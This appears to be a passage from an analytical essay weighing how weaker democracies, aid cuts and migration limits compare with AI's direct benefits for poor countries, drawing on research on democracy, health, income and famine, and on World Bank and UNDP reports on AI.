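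Tariffs show how much limits on a president's power can matter to a small country. In April 2025 President Trump used emergency powers to announce tariffs on most of the world without a vote in Congress. The rate for Lesotho, a poor country that sells clothes to American brands, was 50%. He suspended it within days and later settled on 15%, but by then buyers had cancelled orders and factories had laid off workers. The Supreme Court restored the limit on the president's power in February 2026, when it ruled that the emergency law did not allow such tariffs, but the ruling came ten months after the announcement, too late to help some of those workers.

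### What courts do for people who cannot vote

Liberal democracy protects some people who cannot vote, because many basic rights belong to everyone in the country, not just citizens. In 1886 the US Supreme Court ruled for a Chinese laundry owner in San Francisco, where officials had refused permits to Chinese applicants while giving them to almost everyone else. In 1982 it stopped Texas from keeping children out of public schools for being in the country illegally. Migrants in Qatar had no comparable protection when their employers could stop them from leaving.

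Courts do much less for people who are still abroad. A Honduran who is denied a US work visa can rarely challenge the decision in court, and in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. So even strong courts would not keep migration open once employers stopped asking for foreign workers.

Migrants' access to public money, which would matter most after automation, is also unevenly protected. In 1976 the US Supreme Court let Congress deny some Medicare benefits to recent immigrants, and since 1996 most new permanent residents have had to wait five years for many federal benefits. Germany's Constitutional Court, by contrast, ruled in 2012 that benefits for asylum seekers were too low to live on with dignity, and that the government could not keep them low to discourage people from coming. A migrant who lost a job to AI would be much safer under the German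 rule.

Migrants' rights also depend on whether the government obeys court orders in time to protect them. In March 2025 the American government flew more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, although a judge had ordered it to turn the planes around. The Supreme Court ruled in April that people facing removal under that law must have a chance to challenge it. The men sent to El Salvador stayed in prison until July, when they went to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

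Giving migrants a vote would make them less dependent on judges. Sweden has let foreign residents vote in local elections since 1976, and the political scientist Kåre Vernby found that municipalities with many new foreign voters then spent more on schools and social services. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote even in national elections. But a government that needs fewer and fewer workers is unlikely to give migrants the vote.

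Equal rights may also make a country less willing to admit people. The political economist Martin Ruhs found that countries more open to low-skilled migrants tend to give them fewer rights. In the United Arab Emirates, where 88% of residents were born abroad, foreign workers have no claim to citizens' benefits. In a rich democracy today, migrants' work can cover the cost of giving them equal rights. If AI did that work, each newcomer with equal rights would cost taxpayers money, in what The Argument calls "redistribution from voters to nonvoters", so the democracies that treat migrants best might admit the fewest.

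## What weaker institutions mean for the poor, set against AI's direct benefits

People who lose foreign aid or the chance to work abroad depend more on their own government. If that government also becomes less democratic, they may lose income, health care and protection from famine. Advanced AI could meanwhile bring them better harvests, schooling and medical advice. After decades of study, researchers still disagree about what democracy does for the poor, and they have much less evidence on what AI does.

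### Democracy and income

Dictatorships often fall during recessions, so many new democracies start out unusually poor, and a simple comparison can make democracy look bad for growth. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) therefore controlled for each country's income in the previous four years. Their data covered 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and included 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it.

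In their preferred model, democracy adds about 0.79% to income per person each year, and about 96.3% of the gain so far carries over to the next year. The total gain therefore approaches

0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

and most of it arrives within 25 to 30 years. It comes slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that after five or six years new democracies are not appreciably richer than countries that stayed undemocratic.

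Two other methods gave similar results. The researchers compared new democracies with autocracies whose incomes had recently followed the same path and found a gain of 20% to 25%. Countries in the same region also tend to change regime in waves, which are less likely to reflect one country's own economic prospects. Using these waves, the researchers found a gain of about 25%. The waves suggest that democracy in one country depends partly on what happens in others. But they spread among neighbours with similar political histories, so they are weak evidence that democratic decline in the United States would bring down a democracy in southern Africa.

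The 20% figure is less certain than the agreement between methods suggests. In the preferred model, the gain after 25 years is 17%, with a margin of error from about 7% to 27%. When Acemoglu and colleagues let each country have its own long-term growth trend, the long-run gain fell to 6%.

The argument about weakened democracies also depends on the effect working in reverse. Estimates for countries that lost democracy are less precise, but they are statistically compatible with a loss as large as the gain. The loss need not match the gain. A country that turns autocratic keeps the schools and roads it built as a democracy, at least for a while, but a crackdown could frighten investors immediately.

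The study also sorts countries into only two groups, democracies and nondemocracies. It counted Bangladesh and Nepal as democracies in 2010, despite their corruption and weak states. A government that harassed judges but still held competitive elections would often count as a democracy too. The 20% is therefore an estimate of the loss from democratic breakdown, and the loss from erosion may be much smaller.

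### Health, with and without elections

Elections seem to matter most for the kinds of health care that foreign donors neglect. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 with weighted averages of 55 countries that stayed autocratic. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15 was 3% higher in the new democracies than in the comparison group, excluding the effect of HIV. For a 15-year-old who would otherwise expect to live another 55 years, that is about 20 extra months.

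The researchers also scored 170 countries on democratic experience by adding up their yearly democracy ratings since 1900, with slightly less weight on older years. Within countries, changes in this score accounted for about 22% of the variation in deaths from heart disease and strokes and about 17% of the variation in deaths from tuberculosis. When the researchers removed free and fair elections from the score, its link with deaths from injuries and non-communicable diseases disappeared. Countries with larger increases in democratic experience did not have higher incomes, which seems at odds with the growth estimates. But the income finding was a simple correlation over 20 years, without the correction for recessions that Acemoglu and colleagues consider essential.

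Some autocracies have made great progress against the diseases that donors pay to fight. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each raised life expectancy by at least ten years between 1996 and 2016, with substantial foreign aid. That aid may have partly replaced the pressure that voters would otherwise have put on these governments. If so, people in autocracies have the most to lose from the aid cuts, because their governments have less reason to take over the spending. Researchers already link the cuts to many deaths.

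*Autocratisation and Universal Health Coverage* (Wigley, Dieleman and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 countries that began to autocratize between 2000 and 2010 with mixes drawn from 119 countries that never did. Wigley and colleagues concluded that the autocratizing countries ended up with lower life expectancy, less effective health coverage and higher out-of-pocket costs than the comparison predicted. This study is more relevant to the argument than the studies of new democracies because it examines democratic decline directly. It still can't rule out that something else, such as a conflict or a corrupt ruling party, damaged both health care and democracy.

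### Do the poorest benefit?

A national average can improve while the poorest gain nothing. Infant and child deaths are a good test of whether the poor benefit, because they are concentrated among poor families and most countries have figures for them. *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (Ross 2006) found that democracy had little or no effect on infant or child death rates.

Ross argued that earlier studies overstated the benefits of democracy for three reasons. They ignored lasting differences between countries, such as geography. They attributed to democracy gains that came from cheap medical advances spreading everywhere at the same time. They also left out many autocracies that published little data, including some of the most successful, such as Cuba and Oman. Child mortality fell by 47% between 1970 and 2000 in the autocracies with the least data, compared with 39% in the others.

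He then analysed all 168 countries with more than 200,000 people, using statistical estimates for the 18% of figures that were missing. His main democracy score was statistically significant at the usual level in only one of 15 tests with different measures of mortality, about what chance would produce. Even that result implied that a move from complete dictatorship to complete democracy would prevent only 0.2 child deaths per thousand each year, while the worldwide average was falling by two per thousand a year.

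Democracies spend more on health and education, but Ross suggests that the money may mostly help people who were already paying for private care. For example, if a city opens a free clinic, a shopkeeper's family may switch to it from a private doctor, and no more children get care than before. A village without a clinic gets nothing from the extra spending.

Newer research is more favourable to democracy. In *Democracy Reduces Inequality*, Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026) studied infant deaths in Africa between 1960 and 2016 by comparing children within the same family, which removes most differences in wealth and background. They found that democratization narrowed the survival gap between more and less vulnerable infants. Templin, Dieleman and colleagues found that democracy's link with health coverage and government health spending was strongest in low-income countries, and that democracies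 were more likely to maintain coverage during recessions.

The results for adults are therefore more convincing than those for small children, and average gains are easier to find than gains for the poorest. Ross's data end in 2000, before some of the largest increases in health aid and before many new democracies had time to build clinics. His explanation is still useful, though, because a government can answer to voters and neglect the poorest of them.

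### Famine, and who pays for ignoring it

The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not happen in functioning democracies with a free press. Famines "don't kill the rulers", as Ross quotes him, but elections let voters punish leaders who let people starve. Leaders also learn early from newspapers that people in distant districts are going hungry.

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 fits both parts of the theory. Local officials greatly overstated their harvests, no newspaper could contradict them, and tens of millions of people died while the Communist Party stayed in power. In India, the Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people under British rule, but the country has had no famine on that scale since independence.

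Democracy does not always protect people from hunger. In Malawi, an elected government sold its grain reserve shortly before a food crisis in 2002 that killed at least several hundred people. In India, about a third of young children are stunted, meaning too short for their age, usually because of poor nutrition and repeated illness. Hunger that kills slowly gets less news coverage than a famine, so governments lose fewer votes over it.

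AI could do part of what Sen expected of newspapers by warning of famine. Software can combine satellite images, rainfall and market prices to predict failed harvests months ahead, even in a country that censors its press. But it can't make a ruler care about the warning. Early warnings can also depend on foreign funding. FEWS NET, the US-funded famine warning system, went offline for months after the aid freeze of January 2025.

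### What AI already does in poor countries

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is optimistic about AI because poor countries lack expertise that AI can supply. A district with no radiologist or crop specialist gains more from a competent program than a city with plenty of both. The report advises most countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local conditions instead of building their own advanced models.

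Some of the results are impressive. In the Indian state of Telangana, weather forecasts made with AI led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their crops, while others saved as much as $560 each. In Ghana, pupils used a mathematics tutor called Rori, which works by text message on basic phones. Those who used it for an hour a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 per pupil. In a trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot learned more about health and sought care more often.

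Other tools worked badly outside the places they were made for. A medical program trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigerian clinics. A system that screens for eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because of the lighting in their clinics. An AI business adviser on WhatsApp in Kenya helped only small firms that were already doing well. According to the World Bank, just 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, so the successes may not be typical.

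Poor people's jobs are safer than office jobs in rich countries, at least from current AI. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in rich ones. Its press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) adds that AI could make workers more productive in about 16% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 19% in rich ones. These figures cover only software that handles text and images, and would change greatly if a robot could pick cotton cheaply.

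Access is a bigger obstacle. In April 2025, about 25% of internet users in rich countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries, where many people have no internet. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and 89% of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. People who can't read could use AI through voice calls, but that wouldn't replace missing teachers or supply the medicines that pharmacies lack.

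### Catching up or falling behind

In the World Bank's best case, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing economies and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. Both groups become richer, but advanced economies gain more, so developing ones catch up more slowly. At these rates, developing economies would take about 56 years to double in size relative to advanced ones, instead of about 25 at the old rates. The gap in income per person would close even more slowly, because developing countries' populations grow faster.

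The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in *The Next Great Divergence*, its December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific, that AI could reverse decades of catching up by poorer countries, because the gains would go first to countries with skills, computing power and capable governments. Yet UNDP also estimated that AI could add around two percentage points to the region's yearly growth, more than the World Bank's best case for developing countries as a whole. The World Bank also warns that AI could widen gaps between and within countries.

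The World Bank and UNDP disagree less than the titles of their reports suggest. The World Bank mainly asks whether poor countries will be better off than they would be without AI, and UNDP asks whether they will fall further behind rich ones. Both can happen at once. For a farmer who can't afford medicine, the absolute gain matters more than the gap, unless rich countries bid up the price of what the farmer needs or use their greater power to set the terms of trade.

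In a 2026 trade model of a rich North and a poor South, AI makes wages in the two regions converge, but total incomes diverge unless the South owns about two-thirds of the rents from AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the regions have equal populations, and a Northern worker earns 50 and a Southern worker 10. AI then does much of the North's office work, and the wages become 30 and 15. It also earns its owners 100 for every pair of workers, one Northern and one Southern. If Northerners own all the AI, average incomes are 130 in the North and 15 in the South. The ratio of Northern to Southern wages has fallen from 5 to 2, while the ratio of incomes has risen from 5 to nearly 9.

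The share of AI income the South would need to own depends heavily on the assumptions. In this example, about 9% would keep the ratio of incomes at 5, but the South would need 37.5% to keep the gap at 40. The share also depends on whether China, which has many of the leading AI companies outside the United States, counts as part of the South. Southern ownership would not necessarily help the Southern poor. If a president's family owned the local data centres, the country's average income would rise, but people in its villages might get none of the money.

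### Knowledge that everyone can use

Some of what AI produces could help poor countries even if they own none of it. Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Vaccine designs, flood forecasts and the formula for a better fertilizer are all non-rival, though a bag of the fertilizer is rival because two farmers can't both spread it. Once someone has paid to produce the knowledge, another million people can use it at almost no extra cost.

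AI could do the most good for people with no money to spend on it when governments provide it. In 2025 India's government sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, made partly with AI, to about 38 million farmers. A company would have little reason to sell to most of them, but a government can serve them all with one forecast.

Owners can still keep non-rival knowledge from others through patents or secrecy. Knowing how to make something is also only part of the work. In early 2022 the South African company Afrigen made a version of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine from public information, but by then people in rich countries had been getting the original for more than a year. An AI that designed a malaria vaccine in an afternoon would save years of research, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it, keep it cold and send nurses to villages to give it.

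Governments often control whether people benefit from a better forecast. India's weather service warned Myanmar about Cyclone Nargis about two days before it struck in 2008. The military government did little to warn people or move them to safety, and then obstructed foreign relief. More than 130,000 people died or went missing. Cyclone Sidr, a similarly powerful storm, had killed about 3,400 people in Bangladesh the year before, after volunteers with megaphones and bicycles helped to evacuate the coast. Bangladesh was also under a military-backed government at the time, so elections alone do not explain the difference. The country had spent decades building shelters and a warning network after a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970. A better forecast would have helped Bangladesh more than Myanmar, where officials failed to act on the good one they had.

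### A worked comparison

Suppose that losing democracy lowers a country's income per person by 20% after 25 years, and that weaker rich democracies add 50 percentage points to the chance of losing it. The expected loss is 10%. The extra yearly growth *g* that would make up for it satisfies

(1 + g)^25 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.20) = 1

which gives about 0.42%, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. The table shows how much the answer changes with other assumptions.

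| Income lost if democracy ends | Added chance that it ends | Expected loss after 25 years | Extra yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 points | 10% | 0.42 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 2% | 0.08 points |
| 6% | 50 points | 3% | 0.12 points |
| 20% | 100 points | 20% | 0.90 points |

The World Bank's best case for developing countries is 0.8 percentage points of extra growth, enough to offset the losses in every row of the table except the last. AI would not have to be very successful to outweigh the damage if average income were the only measure. The estimate of 50 points of added risk is also probably much too high, since democracy aid seems to have had little effect since 2001. A few points may be more accurate, but nobody has measured it.

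The calculation relies on several assumptions that could easily fail:

- Losing democracy costs as much as gaining it brings, and the average for past transitions applies to future ones.
- The extra growth lasts for 25 years, although the World Bank's figure covers only the 2020s.
- The country would have been a democracy otherwise. Many unequal societies are not, so they could lose only the chance of becoming one.
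- AI brings the same growth whether or not democracy survives.

The last assumption is especially doubtful. A ruler who doesn't need voters may spend the gains from AI on surveillance instead of clinics, so countries that lose their democracy might also get less from the technology. But an autocrat who wanted growth might build power lines faster than a divided parliament would.

The argument about weakened democracies compares two worlds with the same AI, one of which has weaker democracies. Growth from AI occurs in both, so it doesn't refute the argument even if it offsets the harm to poor people. They could be much richer than today and still have a tenth less than they would have had if democracies had stayed strong.

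Averages also hide how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which the poorest 40% receive 15. If the end of democracy cuts everyone's income by a tenth, they receive 13.5. If AI then adds 10 to the national income and all of it goes to the owners of mines and data centres, total income returns to 100, but the poorest still receive 13.5, so none of their loss has been offset.

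The expected loss of 10% averages two possible outcomes for a country. Either democracy survives, or it ends and people are 20% poorer. If it ends, people may also be imprisoned for joining a union or lose their land to an official's relative, with no court that would hear their case. National income does not count these losses, and some of them can raise it, as when a government clears a village to open a profitable mine.

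### Three kinds of country

The balance depends on what a country sells and whether it is a democracy. To isolate these differences, suppose AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth everywhere, making incomes about 8% higher after 25 years, and foreign neglect adds 20 percentage points to the risk of losing democracy. Suppose also that the service exporter loses office work worth 4% of its income, roughly what the Philippines would lose if half its outsourcing revenue disappeared and nothing replaced it. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

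| Country | Gain from AI | Lost exports | Expected loss from weaker democracy | Change in average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income farming democracy | +8% | None | −4% | About +3% |
| Democracy that exports office services | +8% | −4% | −4% | About −1% |
| Oil-exporting autocracy | +8% | None | None to lose | About +8% |

Malawi resembles the farming democracy. Most of its people grow food, few have jobs that a chatbot could do, and better forecasts or crop advice could help them soon, as long as they have phones. Its institutions are worth protecting. In 2020 its judges annulled a flawed presidential election, and the opposition won the new vote. But Malawi relies on donors for most of its health spending. A family could gain from a better harvest and still lose a child to malaria because the clinic had run out of drugs, a loss that average incomes would not show.

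In the service exporter, AI does direct harm that has nothing to do with democracy. The World Bank cites one large freelance platform on which work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. Some studies suggest, however, that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive. The people who lost work would mostly be middle-class graduates in cities. Poorer people would be affected later, when those graduates stopped hiring drivers and cleaners or sent less money to their villages. The country might also face a backlash from educated people who had lost their jobs, which would put its democracy at risk independently of events abroad.

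The oil state ranks best in the table partly because the table omits most of what matters there. Oil money can save lives without elections. Ross notes that infant mortality fell by 82% on average between 1970 and 2000 in six wealthy oil autocracies, compared with 43% in other autocracies. But the ruler decides whether the poor share in the money, as the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows. AI could make unrest easier to control, and it could raise the ruler's income if data centres pay well for gas and electricity. In the Gulf, many of the poorest people are migrants. If robots replaced them, their families in Nepal or Bangladesh would lose the wages, and the oil state's average income would probably rise.
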